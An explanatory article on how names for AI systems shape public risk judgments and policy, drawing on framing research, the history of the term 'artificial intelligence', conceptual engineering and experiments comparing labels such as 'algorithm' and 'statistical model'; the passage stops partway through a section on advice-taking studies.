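# How contested labels for AI systems shape risk judgments and policy debate

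## How a word for a machine can change a judgment of its risk

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the usual name for computer systems that do things that would take intelligence in a person, such as translating a letter or reading an X-ray. Critics have objected to the name since the 1950s, and they also object to newer terms such as "hallucination" (for a chatbot's false statements) and "frontier model" (for the most capable systems). Critics argue that some of these terms are inaccurate, and that the wrong word makes people fear the systems too much or too little, which leads legislators to write the wrong laws. Psychologists, political scientists and lawyers have studied such effects for decades, mostly on topics unrelated to AI, and their findings are mixed.

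Suppose a bank runs a program that reads loan applications, uses past loans to estimate each applicant's risk of default, and sends out the refusal letters itself. The bank could truthfully call it a statistical model, an algorithm, an AI or an agent. "Statistical model" will probably make a reader think of error rates and whether the past loans were a fair sample. "Algorithm" sounds like a fixed procedure, which banks have always had. "AI" suggests a machine that thinks, and perhaps raises a doubt about whether anyone at the bank understands it. "Agent" sounds like something with its own aims, which it might pursue in ways the bank never intended. The program does the same thing under all four names, so an applicant's chance of being wrongly refused doesn't change.

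Published debate about AI shows a similar pattern. *AI is Like…*, a literature review of metaphors for AI in policy, lists 55 descriptions of the technology and what each tends to emphasise to policymakers. "Just better algorithms" tends to emphasise business as usual and conventional regulation of information technology. "Agent" tends to emphasise incentives, the difficulty of controlling anyone who acts on your behalf, and a drift of power away from humans. "Autocomplete on steroids" tends to emphasise bias and mimicry without true understanding. The list records how experts argue but does not measure what members of the public conclude when they encounter these words.

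A *label* is a word or phrase that names an AI system, a kind of system, or something a system does. A label expresses a *concept*, which is a way of sorting things. Its *extension* is the set of things it applies to, and its *connotation* is the feelings and associations it carries. The bank's program is in the extension of all four labels above, but their connotations differ.

The label "AI" expresses several concepts. *Defining AI in Policy versus Practice* (Krafft, Young and colleagues, 2019) surveyed two samples of AI researchers, of 98 and 86 people, and compared their answers with the definitions in published policy documents. The researchers favoured definitions based on technical function, while the policy documents compared machines with human thought and behaviour. A functional definition covers a lot of ordinary software already in use. In 2019 a definition based on human likeness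 fitted mostly machines that nobody had built, and Krafft and colleagues worried that regulators who used it would overlook the harms of existing systems. Today's chatbots fit such a definition far better, but it can still miss software that nobody would compare with a person.

### Five routes from a word to a judgment

A label can affect a judgment of risk in at least five ways, and one word may work through several of them at once.

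The same word may mean different things to different people. City employees in Seattle did not count automated licence-plate readers as AI, according to earlier research that Krafft and colleagues draw on. An employee who thinks that way can worry about AI without considering the cameras. In a British survey that they also cite, 622 people described AI in their own words. Of these, 261 mentioned computers doing things like learning or deciding, and 155 equated AI with robots. If those two groups were asked how dangerous AI is, they would be rating different things. The survey predates ChatGPT, so the shares have very likely changed since.

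A word can also lead readers to infer things that nobody said. Someone who reads that an "agent" refused a loan may infer that the software wanted something. *What if we chose new metaphors for artificial intelligence?* (2021), a European Parliament briefing, points out that "AI" itself relies on a metaphor for a human quality. The name of the whole field can therefore prompt similar inferences.

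A word can also change a judgment of risk through the feeling it carries. The economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon (1996), in *The Sciences of the Artificial*, looked up "artificial" in his dictionary and found "sham", "spurious" and "trumped up" among the synonyms, and "honest" and "genuine" among the opposites. A person can sense that negative tone without drawing any conclusion about what a machine does.

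What a legal rule covers depends on its labels. If an ordinance requires a review of every "AI" system, staff may leave out licence-plate readers because they do not think of them as AI. The field offers lawmakers no clear boundary. In *Artificial Intelligence Current Status and Future Potential*, Simon counted automatic welding in a factory as automation and welding on an irregular sea bottom as a possible case of AI, but held that automation merges gradually into AI. Courts in many jurisdictions read a statute's terms by their ordinary meaning, and *AI is Like…* warns that a judge may therefore apply a phrase like "frontier AI" in a way that specialists would not recognise.

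Finally, a word can show which camp the speaker belongs to. In eNCA's *AI rebrand unlikely to win over sceptical public, experts warn* (2026), a Washington lobbyist predicts that companies will use "super intelligence", the US executive branch's name for AI since September 2026, when communicating with the administration. A listener who knows this can infer something about the speaker's views, or whom the speaker hopes to please, and may trust the rest of the message more or less as a result.

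### Equivalence, emphasis and metaphor

Researchers call the choice of one description over another *framing*, and they sort its varieties by what else changes when the words change.

*Equivalence framing* describes the same facts in different words. *The Implications of Framing Effects for Citizen Competence* (Druckman, 2001) recounts the best-known case, an experiment by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman. Respondents read that a disease would probably kill 600 people and chose between two programmes. Programme A would save 200 people for certain. Programme B had a one-third chance of saving all 600 and a two-thirds chance of saving nobody, which also averages 200 lives saved. A second group read about the same programmes, described by deaths instead of lives saved. Under A, 400 people would die. Under B, there was a one-third chance that nobody would die and a two-thirds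 chance that all 600 would. The certain option, A, was chosen by 72% of the first group but only 22% of the second.

*Emphasis framing* stresses some facts about a subject rather than others. If one newspaper treats a Ku Klux Klan rally as a matter of free speech and another treats it as a matter of public safety, their readers may form different opinions of the rally, but they will have read different material. *Metaphorical framing* describes one thing as another, which invites people to apply conclusions about the second to the first. *Equivalence and emphasis frames* (Brugman, 2025) classifies it as a type of emphasis framing and gives the example of describing policymaking as poker. Anyone who accepts that comparison also accepts that policymaking involves bluffing and has a single winner. Talk of an AI "race" has a similar effect. The European Parliament briefing finds that metaphors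 for AI emphasize competition over cooperation.

Only equivalence framing, which changes the wording but not the information, isolates the effect of a word. Cacciatore, Scheufele and Iyengar (2016) argue in *The End of Framing as we Know it* that an emphasis frame changes what the audience is told as well as how it sounds. For example, one article could call the bank's program an agent and mention that no employee checks its letters, while another calls it a statistical model and describes how the bank tested it. If readers of the first article are more alarmed, the lack of employee checks may explain all of the difference. The design to look for in experiments on terms for AI is therefore one that keeps the description the same and changes only the name.

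Even that design has a weakness, because two logically equivalent descriptions can still tell a listener different things if the listener considers why the speaker chose one over the other. In *Information leakage from logically equivalent frames*, Sher and McKenzie (2006) therefore propose a stricter standard, information equivalence, which holds only when the choice of frame supports no inference relevant to the decision. In Brugman's example, a politician who reports that two-thirds of voters back a policy probably reveals support for it, while one who reports that a third oppose it hints at disapproval.

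It is very hard to show that two labels differ only in wording. In the mid-1970s, between 44% and 48% of Americans would "not allow" a Communist to give a speech, while only about 22% would "forbid" it. Most people would say the two phrases mean the same thing, yet Druckman counts such cases as equivalence framing only if researchers can show that the two wordings do not amount to two different questions. Equivalence is harder to show for "limited English proficient" and "emergent bilingual", two labels American schools use for a child whose first language is not English. In *The Psychology of Framing*, Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) observe that these labels convey different ideas of the child's ability and potential. Their review treats most framing effects as a sensible response to messages that differ in information. If that is right, a person who grows warier on hearing "agent"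 instead of "algorithm" has not necessarily made an error. The speaker may have chosen "agent" because the program acts without supervision, and the listener may have guessed that.

Few experiments also isolate the effect of wording. A review by Brugman and a colleague found that roughly one in ten frames in experiments on political communication was an equivalence frame, which changes the words but keeps the facts constant. Researchers have some reason for this, since politicians and journalists seldom change only the words, and an experiment that does so can look little like politics. Much of the evidence people cite for the power of framing therefore concerns words and content together, and provides little information about the effect of a new name alone.

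### The naming of "artificial intelligence"

The earliest known use of the phrase "artificial intelligence" is in a funding request, *A Proposal for the Dartmouth Summer Research Project on Artificial Intelligence* (McCarthy, Minsky and colleagues, 1955). It proposed that ten people spend two months of 1956 at Dartmouth College in New Hampshire, working from the conjecture that science can in principle describe any feature of intelligence precisely enough for a machine to simulate it.

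John McCarthy, then a mathematician at Dartmouth, chose the name "artificial intelligence" in reaction to a more cautious title. He and Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, had been collecting papers for a volume called *Automata Studies*. Shannon wanted a modest title, which ruled out any mention of machine intelligence, and McCarthy found many of the papers they received pedestrian. McCarthy (1987) recalled in *The Dartmouth Conference* that he wanted to "nail the flag to the mast" for the summer project, so he picked a name that made its ambition clear. His account is hard to reconcile with the eNCA article, which describes the phrase as a deliberately abstract banner for people from several disciplines. McCarthy was writing from memory, however, and thought he might have heard the phrase before.

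Simon and his collaborator Allen Newell, who had brought a working program called the Logic Theory Machine to Dartmouth, did not take up the term "artificial intelligence" at first. For some years they went on calling their field "complex information processing". They also used "simulation of cognitive processes", but Simon noticed that this was no safer, since his dictionary listed "counterfeit" and "pretend" under "simulate". In a footnote to his book, first published in 1969, he conceded that "it may prove easier to cleanse the phrase than to dispense with it." He expected that familiarity would in time protect "artificial intelligence" from easy rhetorical attacks. In a later talk, Simon still thought he might prefer another label. He attributed the term's success to its boldness, since it claimed some connection with intelligence, while "complex information processing" was bland by comparison.

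McCarthy believed that the name had helped the field in practice. When he and Marvin Minsky, who had co-written the proposal, asked for a laboratory in 1958, they met enthusiasm where they might have met incomprehension, and he attributed this to the Dartmouth project having named the subject. He added that the organisations which resisted the name longest contributed little to the field. His account is an early version of the view that labels influence funding and policy, but he had chosen the label himself, and it remains unclear whether people were persuaded by the name or by the programs.

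### The claim that labels shape policy

Put as an argument, the view has three premises and a conclusion:

1. Labels for AI differ in what they suggest.
2. People judge the risk of AI by what its label suggests.
3. Policy follows people's judgments of risk.
4. So labels shape policy.

Each premise can be wrong. Labels with different dictionary meanings may not differ for the people who hear them. Cacciatore and colleagues argue that a frame affects only people who already have a matching pattern of ideas in mind. People who follow the technology will think of autonomous software when they hear "agent", while others may well think of a person in an office. But a credit analyst may think of the same familiar scoring system whichever of the bank's four names is used.

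People may also judge by something other than the label, such as their own experience. Respondents in the disease experiment knew only a few sentences about the disease, so they had little besides the wording to judge by. Someone who uses a chatbot every day knows much more about it, so a change of name would probably affect their judgment less. Druckman concluded from the evidence available in 2001 that citizens mostly use frames in a competent and well-reasoned way, with isolated exceptions. Flusberg and colleagues, who consider framing more powerful, agree that its effects are not inevitable, because people can always restate an issue for themselves.

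Opinion can also shift without changing policy. *AI is Like…* cites a 2011 study as evidence against exaggerated claims about metaphor. In that study, people who read about crime as a "beast" leaned towards law and order, while those who read about it as a "virus" gave more weight to public-health-style measures. Most people in both groups still favoured law and order, so a government that followed the majority would have done the same thing in either case.

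The conclusion could be true even if the second and third premises were false, because a definition in a statute can exclude the licence-plate readers without changing anyone's opinion of them. This is probably the simplest way a label can affect policy, and attitude experiments cannot detect it.

Policy can also shape which words people use. Soviet philosophers rejected the comparison of man and machine on ideological grounds in the 1950s. Soviet research shifted towards the management of large systems, and the Academy of Sciences did not recognise the label "AI" until 1987, according to *AI is Like…*. Because the label and the research were both missing for decades, a reader could easily conclude that the lack of a label held back the research, when the cause was ideology.

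## What makes one concept better than another

Critics of a label for AI usually prefer another, and they need a standard to show that theirs is better. Philosophers study such standards under the name *conceptual engineering*, which means judging how well our concepts serve us and trying to improve, replace or drop them. Most of their examples come from science and social life, so applying their standards to software takes some work.

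### Carnap's explication

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap set out the best-known method for improving concepts in 1950 and called it *explication*. It replaces a vague concept with a more exact one that can serve the same purpose in some theory. For example, the everyday concept of a fish once included whales. Brun (2015), in *Explication as a Method of Conceptual Re-engineering*, points out that this concept suits fishmongers well. Biologists needed a different one, so they adopted what Carnap called *piscis*, which Brun simplifies to "cold-blooded aquatic vertebrate". This excludes whales because they are warm-blooded.

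An explication has two steps. The first is to say informally which use of the word is at issue, usually with examples of what it covers and what it leaves out. Someone who wants to explicate "true" might explain that they mean a true sentence and not a true friend. The second step is to lay down rules for the new concept. Carnap judged the result by four criteria, each of which is a matter of degree:

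- *Similarity*: people can use the new concept in place of the old one in the contexts that matter. It may still differ from the old one, even about clear cases such as whales.
- *Exactness*: the rules for the new concept leave less room for interpretation.
- *Fruitfulness*: the new concept appears in many general laws, or connects with theories that already work.
- *Simplicity*: among candidates that do equally well on the other three, the simplest wins.

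Temperature meets all four. "Warm" sorts things into vague groups, "warmer than" puts them in order, and temperature gives each a number. With numbers, physicists can state laws that relate the temperature of a gas to its pressure, and they can detect a difference of 0.04 °F, which nobody would feel. Temperature is also similar to the everyday concept of warmth, since things that feel warmer usually have a higher temperature. The match is imperfect, because on a cold day a metal railing feels colder than a wooden bench at the same temperature. Physicists accept the mismatch because temperature is more precise and lets them state such laws.

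The word "planet" is a more recent case. Astronomers had found several objects resembling the nine recognised planets but had no binding definition for classifying them. In 2006 the International Astronomical Union therefore voted that a planet must orbit the Sun, have enough mass to be nearly round, and have cleared the neighbourhood of its orbit. This definition excluded Pluto but kept the other eight planets. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Explication* treats the change as a simple and largely unproblematic explication, because the new definition kept much of the old usage and was far clearer.

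One of Carnap's own explications shows what can go wrong when one label expresses two concepts. Scientists often say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, which can mean that it makes the hypothesis more probable or that it makes it probable enough to accept. Suppose that 1% of people have a certain disease, and that a positive test raises a patient's chance of having it to 15%. If H is the hypothesis that the patient has the disease and E is the positive result, then P(H) = 0.01 and P(H | E) = 0.15. The result confirms H in the first sense, because P(H | E) > P(H), but not in the second, which would require P(H | E) to exceed some threshold, such as 0.9. The philosopher Carl Hempel had shown that several plausible assumptions about confirmation lead to the absurd result that every hypothesis confirms every other. *Methodology*, a supplement to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry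 on Carnap, explains that some of Hempel's assumptions hold for one concept and some for the other, so the paradox disappears once we separate them. Carnap had mixed the two up in parts of his book's first edition.

Carnap did not think that an explication could be correct or incorrect. Several may coexist for different purposes, and his criteria can conflict, since a concept often becomes more exact by becoming less similar to the one it replaces. The criteria also give people who are not building a theory little reason to change their concepts. A fishmonger has no reason to stop calling whales fish just because biologists can state more laws about *piscis*, a narrower concept that excludes whales. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, argues that precision and consistency give people a reason to adopt a new concept only where they already want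 those things. Where they don't, advocates of the new concept have to look at what it does for the people who use it.

### Asking what a concept is for

A philosopher who asks "What is knowledge?" may be trying to describe our concept of knowledge, or to find out what in the world our talk of knowledge refers to. *Gender and Race* (Haslanger, 2000) centers on a third project, in which philosophers ask, "What is the point of having these concepts?" Once we know the point, we can look for the concept that would serve it best. Philosophers now call this project *amelioration*.

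Haslanger wanted a concept of gender that would help people identify and fight injustice. She therefore defined gender by social position, meaning how others see and treat a person and how law and the economy shape that person's life. Under her definition, women are those in the subordinate position, so someone could be a woman without having a female body. Haslanger proposed this as a revision and did not claim that it captured what people ordinarily mean. She also allowed that other purposes call for other definitions. A doctor choosing the dose of a drug may need a concept that refers to the patient's body.

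The same question helps with the bank's loan program. An official who checks loan refusals needs a concept that picks out software whose errors can harm applicants, and whether the software resembles a human mind matters little for that purpose. A psychologist who compares people with machines may need a concept based on that resemblance. Both could use the word "AI", but each would be mistaken to borrow the other's definition.

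Haslanger sets two conditions for keeping an old word for a revised concept. The word should still serve its central functions, such as helping to explain a core set of the things people already use it to describe. The change should also be politically acceptable, which depends on its goals, its intended and unintended effects, and the setting in which people will use the word.

Haslanger's later paper *How Not to Change the Subject* (2019) separates two kinds of improvement. In *epistemic* amelioration, we learn more about what a concept already covers, as when researchers discover that poverty takes different forms at different ages. In *semantic* amelioration, we change what the concept covers, as when "lunch" stopped meaning a light meal at any hour, or when the legal concept of marriage came to include same-sex couples.

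This distinction matters for the Seattle employees who did not think of licence-plate readers as AI. If an ordinance's definition of AI includes the cameras, the employees only need to learn what it covers, which might take an hour's training. If the definition excludes the cameras, training cannot help, and the city council would have to amend the definition.

### The charge of changing the subject

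Suppose a customer asks whether the bank's program understands the people it assesses. An engineer defines "understanding" as predicting defaults correctly nine times in ten, runs a test and answers yes. The customer could fairly complain that the engineer had answered a different question. Peter Strawson made this complaint against Carnap in general form in 1963. He wrote that to replace an everyday concept with a scientific one is "not to solve the typical philosophical problem, but to change the subject".

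Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise only because ordinary language is vague, and that a problem that disappears when we state it precisely was never a real problem. This is a good reply when the original question was confused, but it is less convincing when the questioner wanted to know something definite. The bank's customer, for example, may have wanted to know whether the program takes account of an explanation for a missed payment, and the engineer's definition leaves that out.

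Haslanger answers that a concept can survive a change in what it covers, and her example is the metre. Since 1798 scientists have fixed its length at least six times by different means, and some of these changes altered the length very slightly. It would be odd to say they abandoned the concept each time, because they were correcting a unit that served the same purpose throughout. Haslanger concedes that the metre is an easy case, since everyone involved knew and agreed what it was for. People who argue about gender or AI often disagree about the purpose of the concepts as well.

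Cappelen, in *Conceptual Engineering, Topics, Metasemantics, and Lack of Control*, agrees that a topic can survive redefinition but denies that a shared function explains this, because reformers sometimes want to change a word's function too. He also doubts that words have useful functions beyond the obvious one. In a passage Haslanger quotes, he says "salmon" is useful because we can use it to talk about salmon. He thinks a topic stays the same because an unbroken history links earlier uses of a word to later ones, much as a society can remain the same society while everything in it changes. "Family" covers different households now than it did in 1819, yet people who argue about what a family is have a real disagreement, with consequences for how they live.

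Cappelen adds that whether the topic has changed depends partly on who is asking. If people stopped treating "Latino" as a biological category and redefined it as a social one, most speakers would still apply the word to roughly the same people, so the topic would seem to continue. But in a medical discussion about failed attempts to find a biological category, the new definition would change the subject. Redefining "Latino" to apply only to blue-eyed Finns would change the subject in almost any discussion.

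Sundell (2020), in *Changing the Subject*, accepts this account of why people ordinarily judge that two speakers are on the same topic, but argues that it fails against a more theoretical version of Strawson's complaint. If we know that two speakers use a word for different things, then one can say "Families are F" and the other "Families are not F" and both be right, so we need to explain how they disagree. Cappelen replies that people fight wars over disagreements of the ordinary sort, so philosophers have no reason to think their own narrower kind is more important. *The Old Problem Problem* contends that Strawson's objection still has no fully satisfactory answer.

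People who write rules for AI can avoid the worst consequences of the dispute over its definition without settling it. When a definition changes, evidence collected under the old one may no longer apply to what the label now covers. If Seattle redefined AI to include licence-plate readers, nobody could compare this year's count of the city's AI systems with last year's. Anyone can check for this problem by asking what the older evidence was about.

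### Who controls what a word means

Even an excellent definition is useless if nobody adopts it. Cappelen divides conceptual engineering into judging the concepts we have, designing better ones, and getting people to use them. He thinks that people can do the first two but have almost no control over the third. A word's meaning depends on its unchangeable history and on billions of conversations that nobody directs, and nobody knows how these facts combine to produce the meaning. Cappelen thinks that English would collapse if it were easy to change, because its speakers would change it in so many different ways.

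Astronomers voted on a meaning for "planet" and much of the world went along, but on Cappelen's account the vote could not guarantee this, because people could have gone on calling Pluto a planet, as some still do. A vote can still settle what the word means in astronomers' own catalogues. In *Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation*, Queloz and Bieber (2022) argue that we can control how much control we have over concepts. Some fields badly need a single technical vocabulary, and so need institutions with the power to enforce one. In other areas, they see liberal and democratic reasons to keep conceptual change difficult.

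Some concepts are also easier to redesign than others. Van de Poel's *The distinction between generic and specific concepts and why it matters* argues that a specific concept can be deliberately designed, while a generic one lacks the clearly defined function needed to guide its design. "Automated loan decision" is probably specific enough for a committee to define well, but "intelligence" very likely is not. A legislature can still define what "AI" covers in its own statute.

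Words also affect people in ways that have little to do with their meaning. Cappelen calls these *lexical effects*. They come from a word's sound, look and past associations, so a new definition may not change them. Herbert Simon, for example, found that his dictionary listed "sham" as a synonym of "artificial". Even if "artificial intelligence" were perfectly defined, some listeners would still hear a hint of fakery in it.

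Lexical effects help explain why people fight over a word instead of inventing a new one. "Democracy" has positive associations almost everywhere, so anyone who attaches their own definition to it gains some of that approval without having to argue for it. In *The Concept of Democracy* (2023), Cappelen argues that "democracy" and "democratic" mean nothing, and that we should replace them with terms that express what we mean. *Keep using "democracy" in political theory* (2025) disputes his arguments as they apply to political theory. If Cappelen is right, a word can keep its influence after it has lost its meaning, and vagueness may even help, because more people can claim the word.

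### When revision serves the reviser

Marques argues in *Amelioration v. Perversion* that a deliberate change of meaning can pervert a word as well as improve it, and that the person who proposes the change may sincerely believe it is good. So although the reformers discussed so far have all meant well, we need a way to judge their revisions other than by what supporters say about them.

In *Conceptual Domination*, Shields, another philosopher, questions whether people who argue about concepts are always looking for the best one. Many are pursuing interests unrelated to inquiry, and Shields calls their efforts to impose a concept on others "conceptual domination". Shields recommends looking at a concept's history before trying to improve it, to see whether people regularly impose it, especially people with formal authority in an institution.

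A bank could use a label to avoid a legal duty without lying. Suppose the law gives applicants a right of appeal against "automated decisions". The bank has an employee click "approve" on each batch of refusal letters without reading them, then calls its program "decision support" in its contracts, staff training and letters to the regulator. If the regulator adopts the bank's term, applicants lose their right of appeal although the program treats them exactly as before. The bank could defend "decision support" as the more accurate term, and it would be at a bank where staff read the files.

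Well-meaning reformers can still be paternalistic, according to *Epistemic Paternalism via Conceptual Engineering* (Kitsik, 2022), if they try to change what people infer without giving them a reason to change their minds. Suppose a government agency thinks the public is too frightened of software, so it orders its staff to write "automated system" and never "agent". The agency may be right about the risk, but the new wording gives people no reason to think so. A public notice that explained how the software works and why the risk is low would respect readers more, and they could check its claims.

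*Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* points out that reformers often work in areas where some people have an incentive to obstruct them. A company that benefits from a loose definition of "AI" will probably oppose a tighter one, however well a philosopher argues for it. The difficulty of changing a language protects the public from a ministry or company that wants to impose a self-serving term, but it also makes self-serving terms that have already caught on hard to remove.

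### Concepts under pressure from technology

Some concepts need attention because the world has changed, even though nobody has misused them. Veluwenkamp, Capasso and colleagues (2022), in *Technology as Driver for Morally Motivated Conceptual Engineering*, argue that new technologies make it uncertain where moral concepts apply, and that researchers often fail to notice when this calls for conceptual engineering. They think recognising this would help researchers in separate debates see that they share a method. *Socially Disruptive Technologies and Conceptual Engineering*, by Veluwenkamp, Hopster and colleagues, introduces a special issue on how conceptual engineering relates to technologies including AI and genetic engineering.

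Responsibility is the most developed example. Suppose the bank's program wrongly refuses a loan. Its programmers could not have foreseen the error, and the manager never saw the application. Some philosophers call such cases a "responsibility gap", because someone was harmed but apparently nobody is responsible. Part of the disagreement is about the concept, since "responsible" can mean deserving blame, owing compensation, or having a duty to explain what happened. The bank could owe the applicant money and an explanation even if no individual there deserves blame. Someone who separates these meanings may find that the gap concerns only blame, and can then ask how much of what we want from the concept depends on blame.

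*Conceptual Engineering and Philosophy of Technology* (2023) distinguishes amelioration, which improves a concept, from *adaptation*, in which people adjust a concept so that it still serves its old purpose in new circumstances. If people want the same things from "responsible" that they wanted before the bank bought its software, adaptation better describes this change to the concept of responsibility. That would also make Strawson's objection easier to answer, since the concept's purpose would not change. *Conceptual Disruption and the Ethics of Technology* notes that contact between cultures, like new technology, can unsettle concepts.

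### Five questions to ask of a label

Together, these arguments suggest five questions for judging a label, though none of the philosophers above proposes them as a set. A label may do well on one question and badly on another.

1. *Do the parties apply it to the same things?* The easiest way to find out is Carnap's first step, in which each side gives examples of what the label covers and what it leaves out. If one person's "AI" includes licence-plate readers and another's includes only chatbots, they may be having a verbal dispute, which disappears once they say what they mean. If they go on arguing, they may disagree about how people ought to use the word, and more examples will not settle that.

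2. *Do the inferences it invites hold?* Write down what a listener would conclude from the label alone, then check each conclusion against the system. If the label is "agent", the bank's program does act without supervision, but the idea that it has aims of its own would need separate evidence.

3. *Does it help anyone to predict or measure something?* This is Carnap's fruitfulness, applied outside science. An auditor who learns only that the bank uses "AI" has no idea where to look for errors, while "statistical model" at least points to the data on past loans.

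4. *What turns on the borderline cases, and who gains?* Very little outside astronomy depended on whether Pluto was a planet. If a company escapes a costly review whenever its software falls just outside the definition of "AI", the boundary deserves much closer inspection, and so does the question of who drafted it.

5. *Can people still correct a mistake?* A wrong inference can suffer from *entrenchment*, which means that it becomes hard to correct because habits, laws, contracts or research have come to depend on the label behind it. A bank can change a misleading word in a brochure in an afternoon. Once the word is in a statute, in thousands of contracts and in ten years of survey data, a correction may cost more than anyone is willing to pay, even if everybody agrees that the word is wrong.

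## Experiments that change the name of a system

Judging a label by the inferences it invites requires knowing what people infer from it. Researchers can test this by giving randomly chosen groups the same description under different names. Results so far depend heavily on the names compared and the job the system does.

### How large is a difference?

Suppose two groups rate how risky the bank's program is, and people who read "AI" rate it 0.3 points higher on average than people who read "statistical model". Whether that difference is large depends on how much answers vary within each group, so researchers divide it by the standard deviation, which measures that variation. The result is the *effect size*, d. If the standard deviation is 1 point, d = 0.3.

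Two groups whose average ratings differ by 0.3 standard deviations still overlap heavily. Suppose ratings follow a bell curve with the same spread in both groups, and one person is picked at random from each. The person who read about "AI" would give the higher rating about 58% of the time, compared with 50% if the name had no effect. The 58% is Φ(0.3/√2), where √2 is the standard deviation of the gap between the two people's ratings and Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

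Small effects take large samples to detect. Researchers usually aim for 80% *power*, which is an 80% chance of getting a statistically significant result if the effect is real. With two groups and the conventional 5% threshold for significance, each group needs about

n = 15.7/d²

people. The 15.7 is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% threshold and 0.84 from the 80% power. An effect of 0.5 therefore takes 63 people per group, an effect of 0.3 takes about 175, and an effect of 0.1 takes 1,570.

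A study with 40 people per group can reliably detect only effects of about d = 0.63 or more. If the true effect is 0.3, the study will miss it roughly three times out of four. When it does detect the effect, it will exaggerate it, because a difference between groups that small has to reach about 0.44 to be significant. So a small study that finds nothing is weak evidence that a name doesn't matter, and a striking result from one deserves some discounting until somebody replicates it.

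### Ten names for decision-making software

In *Look! It's a Computer Program! It's an Algorithm! It's AI!*, Langer, Hunsicker and colleagues (2022) noticed that researchers who study attitudes to automated decisions use very different terms for similar software, and often tell participants little else about it. They recruited 397 people, most of them British, and showed each person one of ten terms: "algorithm", "artificial intelligence", "automated system", "computer", "computer program", "decision support system", "machine learning", "robot", "sophisticated statistical model" or "technical system". Participants rated how tangible, complex, controllable, familiar, humanlike and competent the system it named was, on scales from 1 to 5.

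The choice of term explained 44% of the variation in ratings of familiarity, 36% for tangibility, 18% for competence, 14% for both controllability and humanlikeness, and 11% for complexity. Average familiarity ranged from 2.29 for "sophisticated statistical model" to 4.34 for "computer". People rated AI as more competent than a statistical model (4.01 against 3.44) and less controllable than a robot (3.52 against 3.93). AI scored highest for humanlike qualities, such as having intentions and beliefs, but its average of 2.39 was below the middle of the scale, so people leaned towards denying that it had them.

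This first study shows what each term brings to mind on its own. It can't show that a name changes people's view of a particular system, because it didn't describe one. A person who read "computer" may have pictured the machine on their desk, which really is more familiar than machine learning.

The same people also judged whether the system could do thirteen tasks better or worse than a human, and its name made no detectable difference. No term's rating differed from that of "artificial intelligence" by more than 0.14 points on a five-point scale. Ratings differed between tasks by as much as 1.8 points, with predicting the weather rated highest and diagnosing mental illness lowest. Langer and colleagues suspect that the comparison with a human reduced any differences between the terms, since people may have thought of all ten as just "not a human".

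Their second study did hold the system fixed. Each of 622 people read one of two short stories about an employee called Chris. In one, a factory uses records of past breakdowns to decide which machine part Chris should check. In the other, a customer service centre analyses recordings of Chris's calls to evaluate his performance. The story attributed the decision either to a manager or to one of six kinds of software, and said that the software decided without human intervention. People then rated, from 1 to 7, how fair the decision was and how much they trusted the decision-maker.

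| Decision-maker in the story | Fairness, evaluating Chris | Fairness, assigning work | Trust, evaluating Chris | Trust, assigning work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | 5.80 | 5.96 | 4.61 | 5.38 |
| Sophisticated statistical model | 4.05 | 5.56 | 3.67 | 4.60 |
| Algorithm | 3.74 | 5.73 | 3.06 | 4.73 |
| Automated system | 3.41 | 5.89 | 2.77 | 4.86 |
| Robot | 3.38 | 5.67 | 3.04 | 5.14 |
| Computer program | 3.15 | 5.91 | 2.66 | 5.28 |
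| Artificial intelligence | 3.00 | 5.62 | 2.48 | 4.94 |

When the software evaluated Chris, calling it a "sophisticated statistical model" instead of "artificial intelligence" raised average trust from 2.48 to 3.67 (d ≈ 0.97). At that effect size, a random reader of the first term would trust the system more than a random reader of the second about 75% of the time. The same change raised fairness ratings by d ≈ 0.68. "Computer program" scored hardly any higher than "artificial intelligence" on either question.

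The task mattered more than the name. Trust in "artificial intelligence" was roughly twice as high when it assigned work as when it evaluated Chris (d of about 2.2). The gap between the two tasks, averaged over the six software terms, was 2.3 points for fairness and 2.0 for trust, roughly twice the widest gap between any two terms within a task. People also trusted a human manager to evaluate Chris more than they trusted software under any name.

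No term was best for both tasks. "Sophisticated statistical model" ranked first among the software terms for evaluating Chris and last for assigning work. It had also scored lowest for competence in the first study, so people's general associations with a term are a poor guide to how they will react to it in a particular case. Langer and colleagues tentatively suggest that people expect software to assign work and so pay little attention to its name, but look harder at the little they know about software that judges a person because that use is more controversial. If that is right, labels will matter most in cases that people already argue about.

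The figure of 0.97 should be treated with caution. Each combination of name and task had only 40 to 48 readers, so the margin of error runs from about 0.5 to 1.4. The figure is also the largest of fifteen comparisons between software terms on that question, and the largest of many estimates is usually too high. The word "sophisticated" may account for some of the difference, since it is a compliment and nobody read about a "sophisticated artificial intelligence". The researchers also asked seven further questions about whether the procedure was just, and the name had no significant effect on the combined score. They suggest that opposite effects on different questions may have cancelled out, but the name may also affect a quick overall impression more than it affects considered answers.

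Langer and colleagues took their stories from a 2018 study by Min Kyung Lee, who had found no significant difference in trust between an "algorithm" and a human manager when the task was assigning work. They got the same result when they called the software a "computer program" or a "robot". With the other four terms, people trusted the software significantly less than the manager. The researchers conclude that whether a replication succeeds can depend on the choice of term. But one of those four terms was "algorithm", the word Lee had used, so something besides the name, possibly chance, must explain part of the discrepancy.

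In the earlier *Effect of wordings on public perception toward Artificial Intelligence*, Ragot, Martin and Michaud-Redon (2020) gathered words related to AI in a study of 705 people, then tested with 552 people how such terms affected anxiety about AI. People viewed computers more positively than "robots" or "new technologies". This fits the high familiarity of "computer" in Langer and colleagues' first study, but it has the same weakness as evidence about names. A person may reasonably be more anxious about a robot than a desktop computer because a robot can knock someone over.

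Both papers appeared before ChatGPT was released in November 2022. In Langer and colleagues' first study, "artificial intelligence" scored 2.98 for familiarity, close to the middle of the scale. Hundreds of millions of people have used a chatbot since, so the familiarity ratings are probably out of date. The finding that the task matters more than the name is less likely to have changed, because it doesn't depend on how well people know any one term.

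### "Chatbot", "teammate" and "employee"

In *The influence of terminology on use and preference in algorithmic systems*, Chacon, Montecino and colleagues (2026) asked 115 people whether they would prefer advice from a human or from a system under various names. The tasks were predicting stock prices and measuring romantic attraction. In a second study, they randomly assigned 568 people to one name and one task, and measured how far people followed the advice.

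The measure they used, the *weight of advice*, is the share of the distance towards the advice that a person moves:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate)

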